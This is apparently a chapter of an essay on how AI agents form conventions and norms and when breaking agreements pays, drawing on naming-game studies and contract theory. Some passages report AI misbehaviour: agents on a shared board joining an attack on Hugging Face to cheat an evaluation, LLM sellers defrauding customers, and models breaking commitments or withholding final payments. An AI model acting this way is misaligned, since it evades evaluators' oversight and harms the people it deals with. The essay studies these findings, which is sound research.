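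Some agreements never spread, however long the agents go on learning. If two workers each deal only with their own boss, one pair may settle on mornings and the other on afternoons. Even if the bosses have a common arrangement for everything else, the two workers have no contact that would lead them to make the same choice. Vouros points out that they don't need to, since their concerns are separate and each has an agreement that works.

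Vouros uses "norm" to mean a convention that everyone accepts, and explicitly excludes obligations and prohibitions. The 5 points that an agent loses for each disagreement are part of its learning rule, not a sanction. Both neighbours lose points, whichever of them departed from the usual schedule, and no agent can choose to impose or waive the loss.

### Who meets whom

Who meets whom can stop a convention from spreading, even among agents willing to adopt it. In Baronchelli and Centola's experiment with people, groups whose network put tighter limits on who could meet sometimes kept several local names. Similarly, a soccer team whose defenders and attackers trained separately might end up with two words for the same space.

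Saab and Abdallah (2026) tested this with language models in *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations*. Ten agents played 200 rounds of a naming game with ten made-up words. Each agent's prompt listed its last few encounters, including what its partner had said and whether they had matched. The models were small by current standards, with between 1.1 and 32 billion parameters.

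The agents needed memory to settle on a convention. When the prompt left out past encounters, none of 45 populations ended in agreement, even though the agents met at random and could reach everyone. When it included the last three or ten encounters, every population reached full agreement at some point. Most kept it, but populations of Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized model, still agreed at the end in only 6 of 18 runs, so reaching a convention and keeping it are evidently different abilities. The larger and smaller Qwen2.5 models did not have this problem.

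Saab and Abdallah then mixed four models in one population and let a program decide who met whom. In 189 runs, the program paired agents only if they already had similar preferences among the words. Only 21 of these runs ended in agreement, and the agreement never lasted through the final 20 rounds. When the program kept the same participants in each round but shuffled the partners, 31 runs ended in agreement. When it also spread the same number of conversations more evenly over all ten agents, 78 did. Pairing similar agents therefore prevented some agreements, but leaving agents out of the conversation for long stretches prevented more.

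Some mixed populations stayed divided even though agents built on different models met often, because an agent can repeatedly see another's choice without adopting it. The designers of a team of agents would need to test the actual mix of models they plan to use.

### How a minority can overturn a settled convention

If every player in the naming game says "gap", the rules give them no way to return to "lane". They can return if some agents are committed, meaning that they always say "lane" and ignore what they hear. A slight increase in the number of committed agents may make the difference between having no effect and converting everyone.

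One can calculate the threshold for a large population that meets at random. Let *p* be the share of agents committed to "lane" and *s* the share that still have "gap" on their lists. Some of the latter know only "gap", and the rest know both words. The number who know only "gap" falls when one of them hears "lane", and rises when an agent that knows both has a successful encounter with "gap". These flows balance when the share who know only "gap" equals *s*². The same calculation for the agents who know only "lane" then gives

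*p* = 2(1 − *s*)(*s*² + *s* − 1) / (1 + *s*)

With no committed agents, *s* is 1 and the old convention holds. With 5% committed, *s* settles at about 0.94, so about 89% of the population (0.94 squared, allowing for rounding) still know only "gap". The right-hand side of the equation peaks at about 0.098, when *s* is 0.81. If more than 9.8% of the agents are committed, no balance is possible and the population switches to "lane". An observer would get little warning of this tipping point, because just below it about 65% of agents still know only the old word.

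In a team of eleven, one stubborn player is about 9.1% of the group, just below the 9.8% threshold, while two are about 18%. In so small a group, though, a run of lucky encounters can be enough to convert everyone even below that threshold.

The threshold varies across models and populations. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, report that theoretical estimates range from 10 to 40% and that controlled experiments with people support 25%. Estimates from real societies vary even more widely, from 0.3% for some changes in language and behaviour to 30 to 40% for gender conventions in corporate leadership. The simple naming game is probably near the bottom of the theoretical range because its agents are easily swayed. An agent forgets "gap" after one successful encounter with "lane", whereas a person who remembers the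 last ten encounters might need more convincing.

Which agents are committed also matters. Lopez (2015), in *Modeling emergence of norms in multi-agent systems by applying tipping points ideas*, simulated 100 drivers who had all learned to keep to the same side of the road, then fixed the preferences of ten of them on the other side. The population changed sides fastest when the ten were the best-connected drivers, considerably more slowly when they had an average number of connections, and slowest when they were the least connected. Lopez averaged only 20 runs and measured the speed of the change, so we can't tell from this simulation whether fewer committed agents would be enough if they were well connected.

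Committed agents also show that losing points for breaking a norm does not always protect the norm. A driver on the wrong side loses a point at every encounter with the majority, and so does the driver it meets. An agent trying to earn points would soon switch sides, but a committed agent would not conform even if it lost more points each time. The majority would have to refuse to deal with it or remove it, and the agents in these models can do neither.

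### Conventions among language models

Ashery and colleagues tested whether language models would form conventions without being told to. They ran a naming game with populations of 24 agents, using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Meta's Llama. In each encounter, two agents each chose one of ten letters. If the letters matched, both agents gained 100 points. Otherwise, both lost 50. Each agent's prompt described its last five encounters but did not mention that it belonged to a population.

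With three of the four models, the whole population was using one letter by about the fifteenth round. Llama 2, the oldest, took longer. Populations of 200 agents also converged, as did populations that could choose from all 26 letters.

The models in this experiment date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones seem to agree more readily. *KoAGE* (2026), a study of how language models handle newly coined Korean words, put agents in groups of four and recorded how often they settled on a shared name they had invented. All four agents agreed in 4% of trials with GPT-4o, 55% with GPT-5 and 95% with GPT-5.6 Sol.

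Ashery and colleagues also found that when agents could choose from the whole alphabet, every population settled on "A". This is unsurprising, since individual agents nearly always picked "A" on their first move. When offered ten letters without "A", individual Claude and Llama 2 agents showed no significant preference on their first move, yet their populations settled on some letters much more often than others.

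A neutral first move can lead to a biased outcome because later moves depend on experience. Suppose agents with no history pick Q or M equally often, but after a mismatch, an agent that chose M sticks with it 60% of the time, while one that chose Q sticks with it only 50% of the time. After a Q-chooser and an M-chooser meet, their average chance of picking M next time is 55%. Over many encounters, a small asymmetry like this can move a whole population to M, even though testing a single agent on its first move would not reveal it.

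In a final set of experiments, the researchers added committed agents that always promoted a new letter. Small groups of these agents were able to get the rest of the population to adopt it.

City St George's, the London university where two of the researchers work, announced the study under the title *Groups AI agents spontaneously form own social norms without human help*. Whether "norms" is the right word depends on the definition. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) accepts it because the populations reliably converge, the agents can affect one another's scores, and different runs end with different names. These criteria describe a convention well, but they don't require any agent to believe that the others should use the agreed name, or to react if they don't.

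The design of the experiment leaves little room for such beliefs. The agents don't know they are in a group, so they can't have a view about what the group expects. An agent also doesn't know who its partner is, so it can't hold a grudge against one that chose differently. It can only respond to a mismatch by choosing another letter next time. The prompt asked each agent to predict a player's next move, as if it were watching the game from outside.

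The agents would also have little reason to enforce a norm if they had one. Once a population has settled, an agent that picks the wrong letter gets −50 instead of +100, and so does its partner. Each loses 150 points, so any agent that is trying to score well will conform without pressure from others. An experimenter could use Guala and Mittone's method to test whether the convention has any normative force. After the population settled, the experimenter would make it possible for one agent to earn more by switching, and would let its partners see that it had switched and respond.

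### How group size changes the result

Which convention wins may depend on the size of the group, even if all the agents are copies of the same model. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025; published in *PNAS* in 2026), Flint, Aiello and colleagues examined populations ranging from a single agent to tens of thousands. Because running a language model for every move would have cost too much, they first recorded how likely each of four models was to choose each of two words after every possible recent history. Simulated agents then drew their choices from those probabilities.

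They used pairs of words on which bias would matter, and compared what single agents preferred with what populations of 24 settled on. Interaction changed the preference in three ways:

- **It could amplify a preference.** Llama agents already leaned towards "Mexican" over "American", and their populations settled on it more often than the leaning alone would suggest.
- **It could create one.** Agents with no initial preference between "White" and "African" formed populations that favoured "African".
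- **It could reverse one.** Llama agents leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but populations of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

The word a population settled on also depended on the model. Single agents of all four models behaved almost identically when offered "her" and "his", yet Qwen and Phi populations settled on "her" while GPT-4o and Llama populations settled on "his".

The favoured word won more often in larger populations. When GPT-4o agents had to choose between "White" and "African", populations of four increasing sizes chose "African" in 63%, 72%, 98% and 100% of runs. The population size at which the result became certain ranged from two agents for one combination of model and words to about ten thousand for another. A few combinations did not fit the pattern; for instance, large Llama populations choosing between "old" and "young" often failed to settle on either word.

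Flint and colleagues explain the trend with an equation for very large populations. Let *x*ₖ be the share of agents whose memory of recent encounters is *k*. Then

d*x*ₖ/d*t* = −*x*ₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ *x*ᵢ *x*ⱼ *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*)

The first term covers agents that lose memory *k* in a new encounter. The double sum covers agents that gain it. An agent with memory *i* meets one with memory *j* at a rate *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ, and ends up with memory *k* with probability *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*). The equation is deterministic, so agents that start with empty memories always follow the same path to the same result. But in a small population, the first few encounters can by chance put either word ahead, and the other agents then copy it.

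Population size affects how far a local agreement can spread. In a team of eleven, a word that two players agree on early has a fair chance of being adopted by everyone, even if the model slightly favours another. A few pairs that start with the less favoured word will hardly affect the outcome among ten thousand copies of the model. The result comes from the model's habits, amplified as the agents interact, and might be one that neither the model's designers nor any single agent would have chosen.

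The agents here play the same kind of game as Ashery and colleagues' agents, and no agent can object to another's choice, so their agreements are also conventions. The certainty of the outcome in large populations comes entirely from how the agents respond to their own recent encounters, and a designer should not mistake it for obedience.

### Do conventions spread outside the laboratory?

A naming game puts pressure on agents to agree, because every agent has to name the same thing in every round and earns nothing until a partner uses the same name. Agents in ordinary use are under less pressure, since they have other things to do and can describe a thing instead of naming it.

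*AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies* (2026), by a team that includes Henry Price and Andrea Baronchelli, follows names that agents coined on a public social network, in 40 grid worlds and in eight simulated towns. The data consist of 2,557,395 messages by 44,845 agents or accounts. Agents coined plenty of names in all of these places, but only a few caught on. Agents were more likely to adopt a name if they had been exposed to it, and adoption was highest near the agent that had coined it. In the towns and on the social network, shorter names did better.

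These are associations in observed data. An agent near the coiner may adopt a name because it has read the name, but it may also be working on the same task and need the name more. Most of the names that spread through a whole town within hours were for tools and proposals, which several agents would have had to discuss. When agents in one town tried to write outside their simulation, a burst of new names followed. In follow-up experiments, agents invented labels for objects with no distinguishing features, and separate populations settled on different labels. So the agents can form arbitrary conventions when they have no other basis for choosing a name, as in the naming game, but most names they coin in daily use reach only a few neighbours.

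Agents appear even less social on Moltbook, a discussion site where only AI agents post. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) studied the site when it had about 2.6 million registered agents. They defined AI socialisation as a change in an agent's observable behaviour caused by sustained interaction in an AI-only society, and looked for it in several ways.

The researchers tracked vocabulary by calculating what share of the phrases in use each day was new and what share had disappeared. Both shares should have fallen towards zero if the agents had been settling on a common way of speaking. Instead, the share of new phrases dropped after the first burst of activity but levelled off above zero, while the share that disappeared rose and then stayed within a steady range, so new phrases kept replacing old ones. The researchers tracked content by converting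 each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The average post was nearly the same from one day to the next, but individual posts remained very different from one another.

The steady average is weak evidence that the agents influenced one another, because an average over tens of thousands of posts would stay nearly constant even if they never read each other's posts. The variety of the posts is not strong evidence against norms, because a forum can have strict rules of conduct and still cover unrelated topics. The most relevant finding is that individual agents barely changed in response to the community's reactions or to the agents they talked to. Li and colleagues conclude that what an agent posted depended mainly on its underlying model or initial prompt.

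To test whether the agents had common points of reference, Li and colleagues planted 45 posts asking about influential users and notable posts, according to the technology news site The Decoder. They report that the community had no shared memory of either, and that agents referred to users and posts they had made up. The most influential accounts changed from day to day, so no lasting group of leaders formed.

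*Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities* (2026) reports that some words did spread. One example is "crustafarian", a word for followers of a religious movement that agents founded on Moltbook. It reached more than 80 sub-communities but only 521 agents, about 0.3% of the more than 170,000 registered agents that the paper counts.

Unlike the agents in the naming games, those on Moltbook could show approval and disapproval by commenting on posts and voting for them. But they don't seem to have changed their behaviour in response. In the same way, if player 7 ignored its teammates' shouts, the goalkeeper's complaints about an empty wing would not turn the wingers' agreement into a working norm.

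Among these settings, the closest thing to a norm emerged on a shared message board that AI agents discovered while OpenAI was evaluating them. Baronchelli's essay summarises an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The agents developed conventions for identifying themselves, exchanging files and managing common resources. Words such as "HOLD", "VETO", "owner" and "STOP" began to affect what agents did. An agent that ignores a veto defies another agent's demand, which is more serious than the misunderstanding caused by using the wrong name for an object.

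When some agents posted under others' names, a number of agents began to sign their messages cryptographically so that readers could check who had written them. This made that kind of breach harder to commit without punishing anyone. There were also signs of unwelcome group pressure. One project on the board was an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which the agents hoped would help them cheat on an evaluation. Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong and outside their task, but joined in because helping the group seemed useful.

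## What does breaking an agreement cost, and when does breaking it pay?

In the naming games, an agent that dropped the agreed word lost points at once, so the convention needed no protection. Agreements are harder to keep when an agent can gain by breaking them. A winger may see a chance to score, or a trading program may promise its goods to one buyer and get a better offer from another the next day. If the agent weighs gains against losses, its choice depends on the breach cost.

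### Where the cost comes from

The most direct source is a contractual penalty. *M3-BENCH* (2026), a collection of games for testing language-model agents, includes a simple one. Two agents each put down a deposit of 2, then choose whether to cooperate or breach. If both cooperate, they earn 3 each, and if both breach, they earn 1 each. If only one breaches, it earns 5 minus its deposit, while its partner gets nothing except that deposit. The table gives an agent's earnings with and without the deposits:

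| | Partner cooperates | Partner breaches |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate, no deposits** | 3 | 0 |
| **Breach, no deposits** | 5 | 1 |
| **Cooperate, with deposits** | 3 | 2 |
| **Breach, with deposits** | 3 | 1 |

Without deposits, breaching always pays better. With them, it never does.

Enforcing an agreement requires deciding whether a breach has occurred and collecting the penalty. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) compares two ways of doing this in a game where language models promise to cover certain tiles for each other. In one, a program enforces a structured version of the agreement. In the other, the agreement stays in ordinary language, and a judge decides what it requires when it has to be enforced.

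An agent that breaks an agreement may also lose future cooperation. If player 7 abandons the left wing, player 8 may stop covering for it in later matches. This happens only if the partner notices the breach and reacts to it. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), language models acted as expert sellers, who knew more than their customers about what the customers needed. The sellers committed widespread fraud even though they dealt with customers repeatedly. They got away with it because the customers, also language models, seemed to look mostly at prices.

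Mahoney (1997) points out in *Contract Remedies* that third parties may think less of an agent that breaks a contract and deal with it less. Once an agreement has become a norm, breaking it may also bring sanctions, provided some agents are willing to impose them.

### When is the future enough?

A short calculation shows how these costs combine. Suppose an agent can gain *g* once by breaking an agreement. It would then pay a penalty *s*, and its partner would never cooperate with it again. Let *v* be how much more the agent earns in each round with the partner's cooperation than without it. Let δ be the weight it puts on the next round compared with this one, so that a point next round is worth δ points now and a point in two rounds is worth δ². The future cooperation it would lose is worth

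*v*δ + *v*δ² + *v*δ³ + … = *v*δ/(1 − δ)

The agent therefore does at least as well by keeping the agreement if

*g* ≤ *s* + *v*δ/(1 − δ)

If the gain is 5 and cooperation is worth 1 per round, the penalty needed depends on δ as follows:

| Weight on the future (δ) | Value of future cooperation | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 5 |
| **0.5** | 1 | 4 |
| **0.8** | 4 | 1 |
| **0.9** | 9 | 0 |

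The agents need no penalty once δ reaches about 0.83. A long-term agreement may therefore need less outside enforcement than a short one. This complicates Lybäck's suggestion that the cost of breaking long-term agreements might create a need for norms. If player 7 expects to play beside player 8 for years, it already has a strong reason to stay on its wing, so a norm might add little.

The calculation assumes that the partner detects every breach. If it detects only half, the expected loss halves, and the agents need a penalty of 1 even at δ = 0.9. The calculation also assumes that the agent can't easily replace its partner. A trading program that can find an equally good partner the next day has a *v* of nearly zero, however long the original relationship might have lasted.

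An agreement is also harder to sustain when the agents know which round will be the last. In that round there is no future cooperation to lose, so only a penalty of at least 5 would deter a calculating agent. If both agents expect a breach in the last round whatever happens, neither has future cooperation to lose in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

### Reputation among strangers

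*Social Norms for Online Communities* (Zhang, Park and van der Schaar, 2011) models a large community whose members ask one another for services such as files or advice. Members rarely meet the same partner twice, so they can't rely on memories of past dealings. Instead, each member has a rating from 0 to some maximum *L*. After each request, the member who made it reports what the other did. If the report matches what the rules require, the other member's rating rises by one step. Otherwise it falls to 0. The rules can require members to refuse requests from those with low ratings, so a member who breaks the rules with one partner can lose the help of others.

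In this model, the weight on the future has two components:

δ = β(1 − α)

Here β is the agent's patience and α is the share of members who leave in each round. If β is 0.95 and 5% leave, δ is about 0.90. If 20% leave, δ falls to 0.76, and the agents in the earlier example would need a penalty of about 1.8. High turnover therefore weakens the natural protection of long-term agreements, even if every member is patient. A soccer team that keeps replacing its players may benefit more from a norm than one that stays together.

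The punishment in this scheme is temporary, because a member can regain the top rating in *L* rounds. In the earlier example with δ = 0.9, losing cooperation for seven rounds reduces the member's payoff by about 4.7, slightly less than the gain of 5 from the breach. Losing it for eight rounds reduces the payoff by about 5.1, enough to make the breach unprofitable.

Longer punishments also do more damage when reports are wrong. Suppose nobody leaves the community, everybody follows the rules, and 5% of reports are mistaken. With a maximum rating of 8, Zhang and colleagues' formulas imply that about a third of members are below the top rating at any time.

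A reputation also has to stay attached to the agent that earned it. In the basic model, newcomers start at the top rating, so a member with a bad record would benefit from leaving and rejoining under a new name. Starting newcomers at a lower rating would discourage this, but it would also penalize honest newcomers.

### Do language-model agents respond to these costs?

The condition predicts that, with no penalty and no future interactions, a purely self-interested agent will break a promise whenever it benefits from doing so. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine language models in one-round games without penalties. Each model saw every player's public announcement, including its own, then chose its action in private. The models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios. In games with only two possible actions, they took more than 70%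 of the opportunities to gain by doing so.

These figures are weaker evidence of untrustworthiness than they seem. The researchers assigned the announcements, so the models had not chosen to promise anything. Breaking an announcement also sometimes helped everyone. In one game, the whole group suffers a large loss unless somebody volunteers. If nobody has announced that they will, an agent that breaks its announcement by volunteering saves the group. In other games, though, an agent could gain from breaking its announcement only at the group's expense. Most of the models' written reasoning also showed no awareness that they were breaking a promise, so there is little sign that they weighed the promise against the gain.

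Repetition should reduce breaches if agents care about future cooperation. *When Agents Lie* (2026) reports how often models from three families broke their commitments in each of ten rounds. The table gives the first and last rounds of three games:

| Game | GPT | Claude | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Public goods (players pay into a shared pot)** | 97% → 5% | 100% → 8% | 89% → 90% |
| **Diner's dilemma (players split a restaurant bill equally)** | 90% → 92% | 100% → 21% | 96% → 98% |
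| **Volunteer's dilemma (somebody must bear a cost for the group)** | 10% → 33% | 60% → 58% | 98% → 70% |

Repetition doesn't seem to have a uniform effect. Even the large falls in broken promises in the public goods game don't prove that the agents became more cooperative, since an agent can also break fewer promises by promising less. Breaches also didn't jump in the last round of that game, although they should have if the agents knew it was the last and calculated accordingly.

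The effect of a known ending is easier to see in a contract that takes weeks to carry out. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026), models carried out catering contracts over 11 weeks that alternated between payments and deliveries. Their prompts told them simply to maximise their own utility. Their partner was a program that kept to the contract until it saw a breach, then stopped dealing with them. As customers, agents running GPT-5.6 Sol complied in 83% of turns but broke the contract at some point in 90% of games, typically by withholding the final payment after all the food had arrived, when the supplier had nothing left to withhold in return.

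Depending on the model and role, between 16% and 90% of games against this partner included a breach. Making contracts easier to fulfil did not solve the problem. Prompts that forbade the agents to breach first, or told them they would deal with the same partner again, lowered the rate to between 2.8% and 13.1%, although the agents usually earned less. This suggests that current models can respond to the prospect of future dealings when told about it, but it doesn't show that they will consider it unprompted.

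A penalty calculated for a perfectly rational agent may not work on a language model. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) makes this point about online marketplaces, where complaints may be mistaken or biased and a seller's behaviour depends on the wording of its prompt as well as its incentives.

### Paying to leave

A penalty can prevent breaches, but it can also give a party a legitimate way to leave an agreement. *Advantages of a Leveled Commitment Contracting Protocol* (Sandholm and Lesser, 1996) proposes contracts that either party may leave by paying the other a decommitment penalty. It calls them leveled commitment contracts because the size of the penalty sets the level of commitment, from none when the penalty is zero to binding in practice when it is large enough.

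The usual alternative is a contingency contract, which lists in advance what each party must do if certain events occur. Sandholm and Lesser (2001), in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*, argue that this is often impractical for software agents. The agents may not know everything that could happen, the number of combinations of events soon becomes unmanageable, and an agent may lie about an event that only it observed. Language models alone don't seem to have made such contracts more common. In the main experiments by Sajja and colleagues, the models could add contingency clauses in plain English but never did. With a decommitment penalty, agents don't need to list events, because each can judge for itself whether leaving is worth the penalty.

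Suppose a contractor agrees to pay a contractee 50 to do a task, and either can leave the agreement by paying a penalty of 10. Each will later receive one outside offer, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The contractor's offer is the price at which someone else would do the task, so a lower offer is better for it. The contractee's offer is what someone else would pay it for the same work, so a higher offer is better for it. Neither learns the other's offer, and the contractee must decide first whether to leave.

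We can work backwards from the contractor's decision:

1. If the contractee has left, the contractor is already free and has no reason to pay a penalty.
2. If the contractee has stayed, the contractor leaves when its outside offer plus the penalty of 10 is less than 50. This happens when the offer is below 40, which has a probability of 0.4.
3. If the contractee leaves with an outside offer of *b*, it gets *b* − 10.
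4. If it stays, there is a 0.4 chance that the contractor leaves, in which case the contractee gets *b* + 10. Otherwise it gets 50. Its average payoff is 0.4(*b* + 10) + 0.6 × 50 = 0.4*b* + 34.
5. The contractee therefore leaves only if *b* − 10 > 0.4*b* + 34, which means that *b* must be above about 73.3.

A contractee that ignored what the contractor might do would leave whenever *b* was above 60, because leaving would give it *b* − 10 and staying would give it 50. Between 60 and 73.3, it does better to wait, because the contractor may leave first and the contractee would then collect a penalty instead of paying one. With an offer of 70, for example, leaving gives the contractee 60 for certain. Staying gives it 80 if the contractor leaves and 50 if not, for an average of 62.

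If both had to decide at the same moment, the contractor would leave only for an offer below about 34.7, and the contractee only for one above about 65.3. Suppose the contractor's offer is 38 and the contractee's is 62. Each would be better off leaving and paying the penalty than keeping the contract, but both stay because each hopes the other will leave.

### Why both parties can still gain

Despite this reluctance, the contract in the example is better for both parties than a binding one. The table gives what each pays or receives on average when the contractee decides first, including penalties:

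| Outcome | Probability | Contractor pays | Contractee receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Contractee leaves** | 0.27 | 40 | 76.7 |
| **Contractor leaves** | 0.29 | 30 | 46.7 |
| **Both stay** | 0.44 | 50 | 50 |
| **Average over all outcomes** | | 41.5 | 56.1 |

Under a binding contract, the contractor would always pay 50 and the contractee would always receive 50. Without a contract, they would wait for their outside offers and average the same amounts. With the right to leave, the contractor spends 8.5 less on average and the contractee earns 6.1 more. Each can take an especially good outside offer, while the contract protects them from having to accept a bad one. When the contractor leaves, the contractee does slightly worse than under a binding contract, but its own freedom to leave more than makes up for this.

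Together they gain about 14.7, compared with about 16.7 if they could see both offers and always chose the arrangement that was better for them combined. They fall short because they sometimes keep a contract that would be better ended and sometimes end one that would be better kept. With offers of 45 and 70, both parties stay, though ending the contract would have made them 25 better off in total. With offers of 35 and 10, the contractor leaves and saves 5 after paying the penalty, while the contractee ends up with 20 instead of 50.

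Sandholm and Lesser prove that such contracts can also enable deals that would otherwise fail. In their example, the contractor's offer averages 50, so it won't agree to a binding price above that. The contractee's offer ranges from 0 to 110 and averages 55, so it won't accept a binding price below 55. But if they agree on a price of 52.5, with penalties of 30 for the contractor and 20 for the contractee, the contractor pays about 45.8 on average and the contractee receives about 61.7, so both do better than they would without a contract.

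The order in which the parties decide matters less than the example might suggest. *Revenue Equivalence of Leveled Commitment Contracts* (Sandholm and Zhou, 1999) showed that the different procedures for leaving produce the same total expected gain, provided the parties choose the best price and penalties for each procedure and care only about average payoffs, not risk.

A right to leave does not always help. A leveled contract may be no better for the two agents than a binding one if the contractee must turn down a good offer before the contractor knows its own offer, and would have little to fall back on if the contractor left. An agent's mistaken beliefs can also hurt its partner. If the contractee in the worked example thought the contractor had a 70% chance of leaving, it would wait rather than leave, even for a very good offer, and the contractor would miss out on penalties it should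 sometimes have received.

In a network of contracts, one agent's exit can make it worthwhile for another to leave a different contract, and so on. Agents may leave and remake the same contracts in endless loops. Sandholm and Lesser suggest penalties that rise with time, so that agents can leave for a small penalty at first but seldom undo arrangements that others have come to rely on. A team could treat its positions similarly, by letting players renegotiate them freely in training and penalizing changes heavily shortly before a match.

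Mitsubishi applied the idea to an electronic market for recycling construction waste in Japan. *Designing Electronic Markets for Defeasible-based Contractual Agents* (2013) points out two difficulties that the model leaves out: something may happen that the penalty clauses don't cover, and an agent may find legal grounds for refusing to pay. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) raises a drawback of penalty-based contracts in general, which is that designers in some settings may be unable to attach payments to the agents' actions.

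### The case for efficient breach

A fixed penalty can be too small or too large for the loss it is meant to cover. When the contractor left for an offer of 35, the contractee lost 40 and received only 10 in compensation. Courts in the United States and England usually try to award expectation damages, which put the injured party where it would have been if the other had kept the contract. Under that rule, the contractor would have owed 40 and would have stayed, because leaving would have cost it 75 in total.

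Some economists and lawyers concluded that the law should let people break contracts as long as they pay this amount. *Efficient Breach* (Klass, 2014) explains the argument with a seller that has agreed to supply goods at $10 per unit. The goods cost the seller $8 to make, and the buyer expects a profit of $2 on each. A third party then offers $13, because it can turn the goods into a finished product more cheaply. The seller can't supply both. If it breaks the contract, it earns $5 per unit, pays the buyer $2 in damages and keeps $3, which is $1 more than it would have made by keeping the contract. The buyer is no worse off, and the goods go to the firm that can get the most value from them.

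If the third party had offered only $11, the seller would have kept just $1 after paying damages, so it would have honoured the contract. Expectation damages make the seller pay what the buyer loses, so the seller breaks the contract only when it gains more than that. A smaller penalty would allow breaches that do more harm than good, and a much larger one could prevent useful breaches.

Klass adds that few economists would now defend this simple theory. It assumes that the seller can tell what the breach will cost the buyer and that a court can measure it, and it ignores the expense of going to court. The seller also keeps all of the extra gain, which seems an odd reward for breaking a promise. Many philosophers and lawyers object more fundamentally that a seller who promises to deliver goods has not promised a choice between delivering and paying, and that compensation does not undo the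 wrong.

Full compensation can also make the injured party careless. In Mahoney's example, a buyer has ordered a machine for $250 that is worth $300 to it. Spending $50 on its factory would raise the machine's value to $375, but the money would be wasted if rising costs forced the seller to cancel. The buyer will spend it anyway, because damages would cover both the $50 and the lost profit. An artificial agent guaranteed full compensation would have the same incentive to rely too heavily on another's promise.

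A right to breach is not always necessary, either. Even if a court would force the seller to deliver, the seller could pay the buyer to release it from the contract. For 100 units, the buyer would accept anything above its expected profit of $200, and the seller could pay up to $300 and still gain. The goods would reach the third party, and the buyer would get part of the benefit. Such a deal works when the parties can renegotiate easily, as software agents sometimes can. A decommitment penalty is more useful when they have no time to talk, as in the middle of a soccer match.

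Some breaches are unjustified even on purely economic grounds. A customer that withholds the last payment after receiving everything it ordered creates no new value and just keeps money it owes the supplier. If this were common, suppliers would demand payment in advance or refuse to trade. Klass calls such breaches opportunistic and notes that the economic argument gives no reason to spare them from punishment. Designers should set the penalty for these breaches high enough to stop them. A price for leaving makes more sense where agents may have good reasons to leave that nobody can specify in advance.

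### Losses outside the agreement

The case for efficient breach also depends on who bears the loss. Mahoney's analysis assumes that contracts create no uncompensated gains or losses for third parties. That assumption can easily fail in soccer. Suppose player 7 gains 5 by leaving its wing to try to score, its partner player 8 loses 3, and the other nine players lose 1 each because the defence is weaker. If player 7 compensates only player 8, it still gains 2, while the team as a whole loses 7. The penalty would have to be 12 to make player 7 take into account all the harm the breach causes.

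The other nine players have no claim to compensation under the two wingers' agreement because they were never parties to it. The wingers might not want a higher penalty, because it would restrict them for the benefit of others. A norm could give the other players grounds to object. The wingers could instead extend their agreement to the whole team, but an agreement with more parties is harder to renegotiate.

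Third parties can also suffer when agents keep an agreement. Bagchi argues in *Other People's Contracts* that contract law gives too little weight to the harm that agreements can do to outsiders, and proposes that courts read ambiguous contracts to avoid it. For example, if two trading programs agree to keep their prices high, their customers are better off when one program breaks the agreement. A high breach cost would then protect the programs' profits at the customers' expense.

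## How large must the penalty be for agents to make agreements and keep them?

A penalty for breaking an agreement has no effect unless two agents have made an agreement. One of them has to propose it, which may take time, messages or a lawyer's fee, and the other has to accept. In *Good Agreements Make Good Friends*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2013) built a model in which agents decide whether to propose agreements. Each pair of strangers plays only once, so neither reputation nor the prospect of future cooperation gives them a reason to keep an agreement.

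### Proposers, accepters and cheats

An agent in the model can help its partner at a cost *c* to itself, and the help is worth *b* to the partner. If both help, each gains *b* − *c*, but each does better still by taking help and giving none. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Before they play, an agent may pay an arrangement cost, ε, to propose that both help. A partner who accepts and then gives no help owes the proposer compensation, δ. (The last section used δ for the weight on the future.)

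Each agent follows one of five strategies:

- A proposer offers an agreement, helps if its partner accepts, and otherwise declines to play.
- An unconditional cooperator accepts any agreement and always helps, with or without one.
- A conditional accepter never proposes. It helps if someone else has paid for an agreement, and otherwise defects (gives no help).
- A false accepter agrees and then defects.
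- A refuser rejects every agreement and defects.

Suppose help costs 1 and is worth 4, arranging an agreement costs ε = 1, and the compensation is 2. The table shows the payoff to the agent on the left with each kind of partner. When two proposers meet, only one of them pays to arrange the agreement, so each pays ε/2 on average.

| | Proposer | Unconditional cooperator | Conditional accepter | False accepter | Refuser |
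|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Proposer** | *b* − *c* − ε/2 = 2.5 | *b* − *c* − ε = 2 | *b* − *c* − ε = 2 | δ − *c* − ε = 0 | 0 |
| **Unconditional cooperator** | *b* − *c* = 3 | 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| **Conditional accepter** | *b* − *c* = 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **False accepter** | *b* − δ = 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Refuser** | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Agents occasionally compare their earnings with another agent's and tend to copy whoever earns more. In a large population, a strategy is more likely to displace another than to be displaced by it if it would earn more when half the agents used each. In an even split, proposers would average 2.25 while conditional accepters averaged 1.5. Proposers would average 1.25 in an even split with either false accepters, who would average 1, or refusers, who would average 0. Proposers can therefore spread at the expense of all three.

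Han and Lenaerts (2016), in *A synergy of costly punishment and commitment in cooperation dilemmas*, give the general conditions:

ε < 2(*b* − *c*)/3

δ > *c* + 3ε/4

In the example, the arrangement cost must be below 2 and the compensation above 1.75.

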